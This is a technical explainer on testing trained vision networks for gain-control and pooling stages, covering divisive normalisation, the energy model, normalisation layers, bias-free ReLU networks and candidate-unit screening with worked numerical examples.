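# Do trained vision networks contain gain-control and pooling stages, and how can one test for them?

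## What are gain control and pooling, and what would count as finding them?

Gain control and pooling are operations that visual systems perform on their internal signals. Gain control changes how strongly a cell responds to its input, according to the activity of other cells or the overall contrast of the image. Pooling combines the outputs of several cells with similar preferences, so that the result stays roughly constant when a pattern shifts a little. Both operations change the form of signals about the image before they reach the next step, but neither signals what is in the image.

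Neuroscientists have described both gain control and pooling in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and engineers have built versions of both into artificial vision networks from early on. Training might also produce either operation in a network without anyone designing it. Looking for such operations requires exact definitions and some agreement on what would count as finding them, since "this network does gain control" can mean at least three different things.

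### Networks and cells

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter produces one map of outputs, which Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, call a channel. A unit is one channel at one image position. Some networks also have fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer and counts as a unit. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its output, and it grows from layer to layer.

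The network then rectifies the sum, usually with a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Designers fix the arrangement of the layers, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors.

The cortical side of the comparison comes mostly from experiments on the primary visual cortex, or V1, using gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. A grating has an orientation, a contrast (0 for uniform grey, 1 for full black and white) and a phase, which is the position of the stripes. Physiologists sort V1 cells into simple and complex. According to *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (Hansard and Horaud, 2020), a simple cell has separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it. Effects add up within a region and oppose each other between regions,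 and a map of the regions predicts the response to any stimulus. Cells that don't fit this description are classed as complex. Their main characteristic is phase invariance, meaning that their response hardly changes when the stripes move, although each cell still prefers a certain orientation and stripe width.

A simple cell therefore looks much like a convolutional filter followed by a ReLU, and there is a historical reason for the resemblance. Hadji and Wildes trace convolutional networks back to Fukushima's Neocognitron, which alternated layers of "simple" and "complex" units. The simple units did something close to convolution and rectification, and the complex units roughly averaged their inputs. The Neocognitron also had a divisive step.

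### Dividing by the neighbours

The output of a filter followed by a ReLU has no upper limit, and if the unit has no bias, doubling the image's contrast doubles the output. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997), in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, pointed to two failures of the purely linear account of simple cells. The cells lose gain at high contrast, and a stimulus that evokes no response alone can still alter the response to another stimulus. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, had already proposed a model to address such failures, in which the cells inhibit one another and thereby adjust their responses to the contrast of the stimulus. Researchers call this operation divisive normalisation.

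The calculation has three steps in Heeger (1993), in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*. A linear filter takes a weighted sum of the image. Half-squaring replaces negative values with zero and squares the rest. Then the model divides each cell's result by a constant plus the summed results of a large group of cells. With a general exponent in place of the square, the equation reads:

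Rⱼ = γ · Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Rⱼ is the response of unit j after the division. Dⱼ is its drive, the rectified output of its own filter before any division. The exponent n exaggerates differences between strong and weak drives; with half-squaring, n is 2. The sum in the denominator runs over the normalisation pool, the group of units whose activity forms the divisor, normally including unit j itself. The constant σ prevents division by zero and sets where the response reaches half its maximum. Heeger therefore calls it the semisaturation constant, although the 1993 paper gives that name to σ². The constant γ sets the maximum response.

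Experiments have to determine which cells belong to the pool. The 1993 model had 240 cells covering four orientations, five stripe widths, three kinds of motion preference and four phases, and cells that differed only in orientation shared one divisor. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) instead gave each pool member its own weight and learned the weights from recordings in monkeys. In their fitted model, features contributed most to the divisors of other features with similar orientations, although it is usually assumed that all orientations contribute equally.

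As an example, let n be 2, σ be 0.2 and γ be 1, so that every response is a fraction of the maximum. Suppose a grating of contrast c at the unit's preferred orientation gives a drive of c and adds c² to the pool. At contrast 0.2 the response is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04), or 0.50. Now suppose a second grating, the mask, crosses the first at right angles. The mask gives this unit no drive but excites other members of the pool, so a mask of contrast 0.4 adds 0.16 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The last column of the table is for a single grating at a less favoured orientation, which supplies only a quarter of the squared drive but adds just as much to the pool.

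| Grating contrast | Preferred grating alone | Preferred grating with mask of 0.4 | Less favoured grating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The second column shows contrast saturation, the levelling-off of a response as contrast rises. Raising contrast from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.30 to the response, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 0.14. The third column shows cross-orientation suppression. The mask reduces the unit's response by two thirds at contrast 0.2 but by only about a fifth at 0.8, because a strong grating already dominates the pool. In effect, the mask raises σ from 0.2 to about 0.45, which shifts the whole curve towards higher contrasts.

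The unit's responses to the less favoured grating level off at the same contrasts as the others, although they never exceed a quarter of the maximum, and they stay at a quarter of the preferred response throughout. If the same saturating curve depended only on the unit's own drive, the response to the less favoured grating would keep climbing and reach 0.80 at contrast 0.8, against 0.94 for the preferred one, and the unit would lose most of its preference for orientation. A single contrast curve that flattens is therefore weak evidence of division by a pool, and the curves for less favoured stimuli must also flatten at the same contrasts.

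The equation also predicts that the same grating can excite a unit when shown alone and suppress it when shown with the unit's preferred grating. A single fixed connection, whether positive or negative, cannot produce both effects. For example, suppose n is 1 and a second grating drives the unit a fifth as strongly as the preferred one. With each grating at contrast 0.4, the weak one alone gives a response of 0.13 and the preferred one alone gives 0.67. Together they give 0.48, which is less than the response to the preferred grating alone.

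If the pool also includes units whose receptive fields surround that of unit j, the same calculation produces surround suppression, a weaker response to a central pattern when another pattern surrounds it. Units that share a pool have the same divisor, so the division preserves their relative activity and largely removes the overall scale. Normalising a vector to a fixed length has the same effect, as Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024) point out in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*. They treat the batch and layer normalisation used in machine learning as special cases.

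Gain control is a broader term than divisive normalisation. A network that reduced its responses at high contrast by a quite different rule would still have gain control.

### Combining similar units

Despite the similar names, a normalisation pool is different from pooling. The combined activity of a normalisation pool is used as a divisor, whereas in pooling the combined activity is itself the output.

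The standard account of phase invariance is the energy model. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, developed it for moving patterns, but it works for still ones too. Take two filters with the same position, orientation and stripe width, whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart; engineers call this a quadrature pair. When a matching grating of contrast c has phase φ, one filter gives c·cos φ and the other gives c·sin φ. Square both and add:

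E = (c·cos φ)² + (c·sin φ)² = c²

The sum of the two squares depends on the contrast of stripes at this orientation and width, but not on their phase. At a contrast of 1, the squares are 1 and 0 at a phase of 0°, 0.75 and 0.25 at 30°, and 0.5 and 0.5 at 45°. The total is 1 in each case.

Filters can have negative outputs, but neurons cannot fire at negative rates and a ReLU cannot output a negative number. Heeger handles this with groups of four half-squared cells whose phases are 90° apart, so that when one cell cuts off part of the signal, another carries it. The sum of the four outputs is again constant as the phase changes. The 1993 model also uses this sum in its divisor, which must stay steady while a grating drifts past. Without squaring, the sum of four ReLU outputs varies between 1 and 1.41 times the contrast as the phase changes, so it is only partially phase invariant.

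Another way to build a complex cell is to collect simple cells of one orientation at neighbouring positions. The complex cell can add up their rectified outputs, or it can take the largest, and Hansard and Horaud develop a version with the maximum. Their model cell has the output

C(x) = max |S(x + t)|, for all shifts t no larger than ρ

where S is the response of an edge filter, x is the position (shifts run across the edge) and ρ is the radius within which the edge may move without much effect.

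Sum and maximum pooling both tolerate shifts, but they respond differently to clutter. Suppose a pooling unit takes input from four edge detectors. One clear edge gives outputs of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and a patch of gravel gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum is 0.9 for both images, but the maximum is 0.9 for the edge and 0.3 for the gravel, because it reflects only how well the best-placed detector matches the image. The sum has a similar problem with size, because a larger object excites more detectors and raises the sum while hardly changing the maximum.

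Physiologists measure phase invariance with a moving or flickering grating. A simple cell's response rises and falls as the stripes pass, while a complex cell's response stays high. Hansard and Horaud give the usual index, which is the amplitude of the response at its fundamental frequency divided by the mean response. Values below 1 indicate a complex cell. A unit with a constant positive output would score zero without pooling anything, so a candidate must also respond more strongly to some orientations or patterns than to others.

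### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that a network shows a signature, a measurable response pattern that a given mechanism would produce but that other mechanisms may also produce. To support this claim, one needs the right stimuli, a measured effect, and preferably an untrained control. The control repeats the measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Without it, one can't tell whether the effect comes from training or from the architecture alone.

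A network can show a signature of gain control without having a separate division stage. Burg and colleagues compared several models trained to predict the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys, including one with an explicit division step and an ordinary network of three convolutional layers without one. For each model neuron, they found the striped patch that excited it most (the test), laid the same patch over it at right angles (the mask), and varied the two contrasts. Both models showed cross-orientation suppression, in which the mask reduces the response to the test, in a number of neurons. The effect was not clearly visible in a one-layer model without division. Subtraction is one simple way to produce it. For example, if a ReLU unit computes the test contrast minus half the mask contrast, its response to a test contrast of 0.8 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when a mask of contrast 0.4 is added.

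A stronger claim is that the network computes the function, so that its outputs follow the normalisation equation (or the energy or maximum rule) over a stated range of inputs. Showing this takes a fit with few free parameters, successful predictions for combinations of stimuli left out of the fit, and a comparison with equally flexible rival formulas. For example, Heeger stresses that the divisor follows the energy of the stimulus, not its contrast. A divisor that followed peak contrast would also produce cross-orientation suppression, but it would not match the normalisation equation. Two crossed gratings of contrast 0.4 have a peak contrast of 0.8, whose square is 0.64, but the sum of their squared contrasts is 0.32. In the worked example, a unit that prefers one of these gratings should therefore respond at 0.44. If its divisor followed peak contrast, the response would be 0.24.

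Even a perfect fit does not show how the network does it. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* calls normalisation a computational-level description that various mechanisms can implement. In the circuit studied by Rawat and colleagues, for example, neurons are connected in loops and nothing divides one number by another. Inhibitory neurons reduce the amplification that the main neurons receive, and once the activity settles, the main neurons obey the normalisation equation, exactly for one choice of connections and approximately for others. Pooling can also be implemented in different ways. Hansard and Horaud take the maximum over a range of positions, but they apply all their filters at a single point and reconstruct the shifted filters from combinations of those, so their model contains no row of side-by-side edge detectors.

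The strongest claim is that particular units form a stage, meaning an identifiable set of units and weights that carries out the operation and whose alteration changes the operation as predicted. To support this claim, a researcher has to name the set, trace its connections, and intervene on it. Matching the prediction is the demanding part. In the worked example, silencing the units that carry the mask's contribution to the divisor should raise the response at contrast 0.2 from 0.17 back to 0.50 and leave the response without a mask unchanged. Removing the whole pool but keeping σ should give responses of 0.25, 1, 4 and 16 at the four contrasts, with no levelling-off and the same preferred orientation. If the unit only stops responding, or the network only makes more mistakes, the researcher has damaged the network without showing what the altered units did.

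A stage could involve hundreds of units spread over several layers, so it would be unreasonable to require a single "gain control neuron". But the larger and more scattered the set of units, the more it matters that the researcher picks it before seeing the result, and that altering a similar set elsewhere in the network does not have the same effect. A stage that meets these tests also computes the function, at least over the inputs tested, and a network that computes the function shows its signatures. However, finding the signatures does not establish that the network computes the function, and finding that it computes the function does not establish that it has such a stage.

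### Why a search for nameable features can miss them

Hadji and Wildes observed in 2018 that empirical studies of trained networks had largely been limited to visualising the internal processing. One common method is to collect the images that excite a unit most and look for what they have in common. If they all contain wheels, the unit is labelled "wheel". This method makes sense for units that do represent something.

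Once the circuit of Rawat and colleagues settles, each inhibitory neuron's internal state equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the squared inputs, which is the divisor in the equation. A unit like that in a vision network would respond strongly to zebras, gravel, printed text and chain-link fences. Someone looking at the images that activate it most might label it "busy texture" or call it uninterpretable. Those images can't show that it is a gain control unit, because that depends on its effect on other units.

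The images that most excite the suppressed unit also reveal little about the suppression. A mask that evokes no response alone will not be among them. To see its effect, one would have to present it together with a stimulus that does drive the unit, and a search for single best images would not normally test that combination.

Pooling units have the opposite problem, because their labels can be accurate without distinguishing them from the units they pool. A complex-cell-like unit and the simple units that feed it may all be correctly labeled "vertical edge", and the difference between them appears only when the edge moves. Division could be missed in the same way if it occurs in the connections among edge-detecting units that divide one another's responses, since every unit involved would already have a label.

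## Which layers divide or pool by design, and what can a network do without them?

Anyone looking for gain control or pooling that arose through training must first exclude the stages that designers built in. Hadji and Wildes list convolution, rectification, normalisation and pooling as the four basic layers of a classical convolutional network. But a layer's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it performs gain control. Some layers called normalisation perform none after training, while attention, which is rarely called normalisation, divides by summed activity every time it runs.

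### Layers that divide

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet photo-classification contest in 2012, contains a division much like the cortical one. Its local response normalisation acts after the ReLU, separately at each image position:

bᵢ = aᵢ / (2 + 0.0001 · Σⱼ aⱼ²)^0.75

Here aᵢ is the output of channel i, and the sum runs over channel i and the two channels on each side of it in the network's numbering. AlexNet has such a layer after each of its first two convolutions, and InceptionV1, Google's 2014 network, has two near its input.

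With these constants, the layer has almost no effect when activity is low. If the five squares add up to 1,000, the divisor is less than 4% larger than it would be with no activity. Once the squares add up to more than 40,000, the response falls as contrast rises, because the divisor eventually grows as the 1.5th power of contrast while the numerator grows only in proportion to it. One therefore has to measure the activity to know whether a built-in divider has any effect. One also has to check the version, since the AlexNet in the software library torchvision leaves these layers out.

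Batch normalisation came in 2015 and became standard in convolutional networks. For an input x it computes

y = g · (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + h

where g and h are a learned scale and shift and ε is a tiny constant. During training, μ and v are the mean and variance of one channel over all positions in a batch of images. At test time, as Ren, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, explain, the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the full dataset instead. These are fixed numbers. If μ is 2, the square root is 4, g is 1 and h is 0, then an input of 6 becomes 1 whatever else is in the image. The whole layer reduces to a fixed multiplication and a fixed addition, which an engineer can merge into the convolution before it. So although Rawat and colleagues count batch normalisation as a special case of divisive normalisation, a trained network that uses it has no gain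 control from that source.

Layer normalisation uses the same formula but takes μ and v from the current image, at test time too. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of C numbers, called a token. The layer computes the mean and variance over those C channels for each token separately. RMS normalisation leaves out the mean:

yᵢ = g · xᵢ / √((1/C) Σₖ xₖ² + ε)

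Squaring both sides gives the normalisation equation with an exponent of 2 and a pool of all the channels at one position. The inputs may be negative, and the constant is close to zero, which greatly changes the contrast curve. Doubling every channel barely changes the output, so the layer removes overall scale even from very faint signals.

Group normalisation splits the channels into groups and computes one mean and variance per group over all positions in the image. Its pool therefore includes the surround, whereas a token's layer normalisation does not directly use neighbouring patches.

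Ren and colleagues wrote batch, layer and divisive normalisation as one formula. Each subtracts an average taken over one set of units and divides by √(σ² + the average square over another set). The schemes differ in these sets and in σ, which is zero in standard batch and layer normalisation. Their divisive version used a window of 3×3 or 5×5 positions across the channels. Their layer normalisation pooled over every position in the layer, though the term is also used for a quite different pool.

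They also found that including σ improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, layer normalisation reached 72.1% accuracy, and a version with σ but without the learned scale and shift reached 80.8%. When they let a 32-layer network learn a σ for each layer, the values tended to shrink with depth and approached zero in the last convolutional layer.

A vision transformer can have an effective σ even though ε is negligible. The original design adds a position vector p to every token before the first layer normalisation. Suppose a patch of contrast c contributes c·e to the token, where e is its contribution at full contrast, and suppose for simplicity that e and p are at right angles and both average zero over the channels. The image's share of the normalised token is then proportional to

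c / √(c² + σ²), with σ = ‖p‖ / ‖e‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. If p is a fifth as long as e, this expression gives 0.45 at contrast 0.1, 0.71 at 0.2, 0.89 at 0.4 and 0.97 at 0.8, so it saturates as contrast rises. Random weights would also produce this saturation, so the test needs an untrained network as a control.

Attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, includes another division. Token i computes a score sᵢⱼ for every token j and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

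wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The output is the weighted average Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a list of values computed from token j. With two tokens whose scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third token with a score of 1 cuts the first weight to 0.42, so tokens suppress one another's influence. But the division acts on the weights, not the values, and stronger scores make the weights more unequal instead of evening them out. For example, scores of 4 and 0 give weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

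### Layers that pool

Attention is also a form of pooling. It takes a plain average over the image when the scores are equal and selects a single token when one score dominates, somewhat as maximum pooling does.

The older pooling layers work within one channel, over a small window N of neighbouring positions:

average: y = (1/|N|) Σ aₚ, for all positions p in N

maximum: y = max aₚ, for all positions p in N

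Many networks end with global average pooling, which averages over the entire image. Others shrink their maps with strided convolution, which computes a convolution only at every second position or at wider steps. This saves computation, but it combines similar responses only if the trained weights do so. For example, a strided convolution with equal positive weights on neighbouring positions of one channel is average pooling.

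| Architecture | Division based on the current image | Pooling and downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Local response normalisation in the original version | Maximum pooling |
| VGG16 (2014) | None | Maximum pooling |
| InceptionV1 (2014) | Local response normalisation | Maximum pooling, global average at the end |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | None, since its batch normalisation is fixed at test time | One maximum pooling layer, strided convolution, global average |
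| Vision transformer (2020) | Layer normalisation and softmax attention | Strided convolution at the input, attention |
| ConvNeXt (2022) | Layer normalisation | Strided convolution, global average |

The table leaves out the final softmax, which most classifiers use to turn class scores into probabilities. Its last two designs are the most relevant to present practice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose them as test cases in *Transformers without Normalization* because they were popular, and observed that RMS normalisation has spread mainly in language models.

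Networks can learn pooling exactly, without any pooling layer. A convolution can take a sum or an average, and a ReLU is enough for a maximum, since

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The maximum of two outputs a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Repeating this step gives the maximum of more than two outputs. But a network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and maxima can only approximate division, and how well it can do so depends on whether it has biases.

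### Swapping the divisor for a curve

Zhu and colleagues examined layer normalisation in a trained vision transformer. For any single token, the layer's output plotted against its input is a straight line, whose slope depends on how widely that token's values are spread, because the layer divides by that spread. In the deeper layers, the lines of many tokens plotted together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values fall in the curve's nearly straight middle, and the layer squashes the few extreme ones.

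They replaced every such layer with Dynamic Tanh, which applies the same curve to each value separately:

y = g · tanh(αx) + h

The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1, and α is a single learned number for the layer. A base-size vision transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalisation. A ConvNeXt of the same size reached 83.7% with either. Without the tanh, the transformer reached 61.0% before its training collapsed. The learned α stayed close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it captured their typical scale, but it could not adjust to a particular image. Dynamic Tanh also did not work well as a replacement for batch normalisation in ResNets.

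Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, then searched through many such curves and got the same transformer to 82.8% with one called erf. Networks using curves that grew too fast failed to train. Training evidently needs something to restrain large values, but a fixed curve is enough. So the accuracy of a network with layer normalisation is not evidence that its division helps with classification.

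Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, showed exactly what separates the two. The derivation starts from RMS normalisation without ε or the learned scale, yᵢ = √C · xᵢ / ‖x‖, and asks how output i changes when input j changes:

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (√C / ‖x‖) · (δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/C)

The symbol δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same channel and 0 otherwise. For two different channels with positive values, the derivative is negative, so more activity in one suppresses the output of the other.

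Stollenwerk sets all the terms between different channels to zero and replaces the length ‖x‖ by a constant, 1/α. (The paper prints 1/√α at this point, but its result requires 1/α.) What remains is an equation for one channel alone:

dyᵢ/dxᵢ = α√C · (1 − yᵢ²/C)

If the output is zero when the input is zero, the solution is yᵢ = √C · tanh(αxᵢ), which is Dynamic Tanh up to a scale factor.

There is also a shorter route. Stollenwerk splits the squared length into xᵢ² and the contribution of all the other channels, and replaces only the latter by a constant B:

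yᵢ = √C · xᵢ / √(B + xᵢ²)

This function, the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, is the square root of the normalisation equation with a pool of one. In a simulation with 100 channels, Stollenwerk raised the largest value step by step and fitted both this function and tanh to the RMS-normalised result. The average error was below 0.01 for the new function and 0.33 for tanh. But the other 99 inputs never changed, so a constant could replace them exactly, and the simulation doesn't test what happens when they vary. A closer match to RMS normalisation also doesn't seem to help in practice. In the search by Chen and colleagues, this function reached 82.3%, against 82.6% for tanh.

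Dynamic Tanh scales its inputs by a constant α instead of dividing them by their RMS, so each channel's output no longer depends on the other channels. For a token with two channels whose inputs are 3 and 4, RMS normalisation gives 0.85 and 1.13. If the second input rises to 8, the first output falls to 0.50. With Dynamic Tanh and an α of 0.2, the first output is 0.54 in both cases.

If both inputs double, to 6 and 8, RMS normalisation again returns 0.85 and 1.13, so the first output stays at 75% of the second. Dynamic Tanh goes from 0.54 and 0.66 to 0.83 and 0.92, so the first output rises from 81% to 90% of the second. Dynamic Tanh therefore saturates without suppression between channels, and it gradually flattens the differences between them. Any suppression in such a network has to come from the weights or from attention. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of small language models, uses Dynamic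 Tanh because treating each value separately makes it practical to compute how every input of a block affects every output.

### Suppression without saturation

Remove the curve as well, and the opposite combination appears. Consider a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, with no biases, which are the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums. Multiply the input by a positive number s. Every weighted sum is then s times as large. A ReLU passes the factor on, because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z), and so do averages and maxima. Each layer hands the factor to the next, so for every unit in the network

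f(s·x) = s·f(x)

This property is called positive homogeneity. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) prove it layer by layer, including for skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) also prove it for strided convolution.

Every unit's contrast curve is therefore a straight line through zero, so no unit's response can saturate with contrast, regardless of the network's depth or training.

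Changing a grating's contrast multiplies the network's input by a constant only if uniform grey is represented as zero. Standard preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, which is not quite mid-grey. The leftover grey acts like a bias, so the line relating response to contrast can bend.

Suppression, by contrast, needs only a negative weight. The ReLU unit in the earlier example subtracts half the mask contrast from the test contrast. It has no bias, so it follows the rule, and the mask halves its response whether both gratings are at contrast 0.2 or 0.8. Negative weights on inputs from neighbouring positions produce surround suppression in the same way.

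*Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper, proves that a bias-free ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous, positively homogeneous function. One such function is v²/√(v² + h²), where v and h are the outputs of units for vertical and horizontal gratings. This function multiplies v by its share of the combined activity. A bias-free network can therefore approximately divide one unit's activity by that of a group, as long as the result still scales with overall contrast.

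This leaves a usable test. In a positively homogeneous network, the fraction of the response that survives a mask depends only on the ratio of the two contrasts. Make the mask twice as strong as the test grating and vary both together. The worked example of divisive normalisation, with σ at 0.2, gives:

| Test contrast | Mask contrast | Fraction of the response that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
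| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

In a bias-free ReLU network, the three fractions would have to be equal. Division with a near-zero constant in the denominator, as in RMS normalisation, would also keep them equal, but the contrast curve would then be flat.

### What biases add

Biases break the rule in an orderly way. Write f(x; b) for the response of a unit in a network with biases b. Applying the same argument to inputs and biases together gives

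f(s·x; b) = s · f(x; b/s)

Lowering the contrast to a tenth has the same effect as making every bias ten times larger and dividing the result by ten, so biases matter most for faint images. As contrast rises without limit, the slope of the response curve approaches the response of the same network without biases. A response can therefore stay flat at all higher contrasts only if the bias-free network would not respond. But real images cannot exceed full contrast, so a response that is flat over a limited range can look like saturation.

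Geng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without biases, then lowered the contrast of the test images by multiplying them by smaller and smaller numbers. The version with biases fell from 75.4% accuracy at full contrast to 66.7% at a quarter and 21.8% at a twentieth. The version without biases stayed at 73.8% throughout, even though its units have no gain control. Its class scores all shrink by the same factor as the image is scaled down, so the highest score remains the highest. Stable accuracy at low contrast therefore doesn't show that a network has gain control.

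At full contrast, biases seem to matter much less to classification. When Hesse and colleagues trained networks without them, the share of images with the right label among the top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet and from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16. (Their proof covers AlexNet only if its local response normalisation is removed.) In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) set the biases to zero in networks that had already been trained. AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19 and InceptionV1 lost no more than about 1% of accuracy, while accuracy collapsed in most networks with batch normalisation. These results make it less likely that classification in the older networks depends on bias-driven saturation, but individual units could still have changed a good deal without much effect on accuracy.

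With biases, a unit's response along a line of rising contrast consists of straight pieces. It bends wherever some unit upstream switches on or off, or a different input wins a maximum. Three units are enough to produce a plateau. Let the first give v, the output of a filter for vertical gratings. The second adds up the contrast p of all gratings present and has a bias of −0.4, so its output is ReLU(p − 0.4). The third subtracts the second from the first:

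r = ReLU(v − ReLU(p − 0.4))

Suppose a less preferred grating drives the filter half as strongly as the preferred one but counts fully towards p, and a horizontal mask counts towards p but does not drive the filter at all.

| Grating contrast | Preferred grating alone | Less favoured grating alone | Preferred grating with mask of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
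| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

These responses do not fit divisive normalisation, although an experimenter could easily report it after seeing only that the second column resembles contrast saturation and that the mask suppresses the response. The response to the less favoured grating falls to zero at high contrast, when it should level off at a constant fraction of the response to the preferred grating. The mask has no effect at contrast 0.2 but halves the response at 0.8. Under the normalisation equation with σ at 0.2, a mask of 0.2 would instead remove 33% of the response at contrast 0.2, 17% at 0.4 and only 6% at 0.8.

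Adding more ReLUs makes the imitation of division closer. Four that switch on at contrasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 can reproduce the single-grating curve of the worked example to within 0.05 at every contrast up to 0.8. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, from 2019, points out that ReLU networks without biases are not universal approximators, meaning that they cannot match some continuous functions however large they grow. With biases and enough units, they can approximate any continuous function over bounded inputs, including the normalisation equation. A large ReLU network could therefore pass every behavioural test for division over the range tested. It would then compute the function, in the sense defined earlier, without a dividing step in its design.

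### Which signatures point to division

Each mechanism allows a different combination of signatures. The "fixed curve" column refers to a layer like Dynamic Tanh alone, not the network around it.

| Observation | ReLU, no biases | ReLU with biases | Fixed curve | Division by a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response levels off as contrast rises | Impossible | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| A mask that evokes no response alone reduces the response | Possible | Possible | No | Yes |
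| The mask takes a smaller fraction when test and mask both get fainter | Impossible | Possible | No | Yes, unless σ is near zero |
| Preferred and less favoured gratings level off together, in a constant ratio | Impossible | Approximately, with enough units | No | Yes |

The three-unit network above could still explain a unit that shows both saturation and suppression. The last two rows are better evidence, particularly when both hold in the same unit and for stimuli that were not used to choose it.

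In networks such as VGG16, which have no built-in division, one can also test the role of biases by setting them all to zero, making sure that uniform grey enters as zero, and measuring the contrast curves again. Every curve must then be a straight line. Comparing these with the original curves shows how much of any saturation in each unit came from the biases. In the original AlexNet or InceptionV1, some curvature can remain because local response normalisation still divides the responses.

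## How can candidate units be found before anyone knows what they mean?

Testing for saturation and suppression requires a unit to test and some idea of which other units might be suppressing it. ResNet-50 has more than 26,000 channels, which makes hundreds of millions of pairs, and choosing among them by what they seem to represent would leave out units whose meaning is still unknown. Activity and weights can be used to select candidates without labels or captions, though some of the candidates will be wrong.

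### Activity that follows contrast

A toy example is a layer with five units. Four of them each respond to only one of four grating orientations, and the fifth responds to all four. When a unit responds, its output equals the contrast. Showing each orientation at contrasts of 0.2 and 0.8 makes eight images.

| Measure | Vertical-grating unit | Broad unit |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations that evoke a response | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
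| Correlation with contrast | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with the summed activity of the other units | −0.16 | 1.00 |

The broad unit carries the signal needed for a divisor. The vertical unit correlates weakly with contrast only because the test includes patterns it doesn't respond to. With vertical gratings alone, its correlation would be 1, as it would for any responsive unit in a ReLU network without biases. The images therefore have to vary in pattern as well as contrast. The test also needs an untrained network as a control, because activity grows with contrast even when the weights are random.

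The last row leaves out the unit's own activity. Including it would change the vertical unit's correlation from −0.16 to 0.28, although the effect is smaller in a layer with hundreds of channels. Doost, van Kempen and colleagues (2026), in *Population Coupling of V1 and V4 Neurons*, computed this kind of correlation for cells in two monkeys. They excluded all activity recorded on the cell's own electrode contact and, as a check, also excluded the adjacent contacts, which might have picked up the same cell. In a convolutional network, the safest equivalent is to leave out the whole channel, since it applies the same filter at overlapping positions. Some of the monkeys' cells followed the population more strongly in some conditions than in others, so a screen should use more than one set of images.

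A unit that detects busy texture and passes its output to units that recognise gravel or fur would do well on all three measures without controlling any other unit's gain. A brightness detector would too, if the brighter images in the set also had more contrast.

A more specific measure is whether a unit's activity predicts the scale of other units' responses or their pattern. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, separated the two in recordings from the visual cortex of cats and mice. In their model, a cell's expected response on a given trial is

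response = g · d + a · h

where d is the cell's usual response to the stimulus and g is a gain that all the cells share on that trial. The shared offset a affects each cell according to its own coupling h. The model with both terms predicted the recordings better than a model with only the gain or only the offset.

A trained vision network normally gives the same response every time it receives the same image, so it has no trial-to-trial variation to analyse. Instead, one can place the same central patterns on different backgrounds, fit g and a for each background, and check whether a candidate unit's activity predicts g.

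For example, suppose three units respond to a central pattern with 8, 4 and 2, and the candidate's activity rises from 0 to 1 on one background and to 3 on another. If the candidate divides the responses by 1 plus its activity, they become 4, 2 and 1 on the first background and 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second. The first unit always responds twice as strongly as the second. If the candidate instead subtracts its activity, and negative results are set to 0, the responses become 7, 3 and 1 on the first background and 5, 1 and 0 on the second, so the ratio between the first two units rises from 2 to 5.

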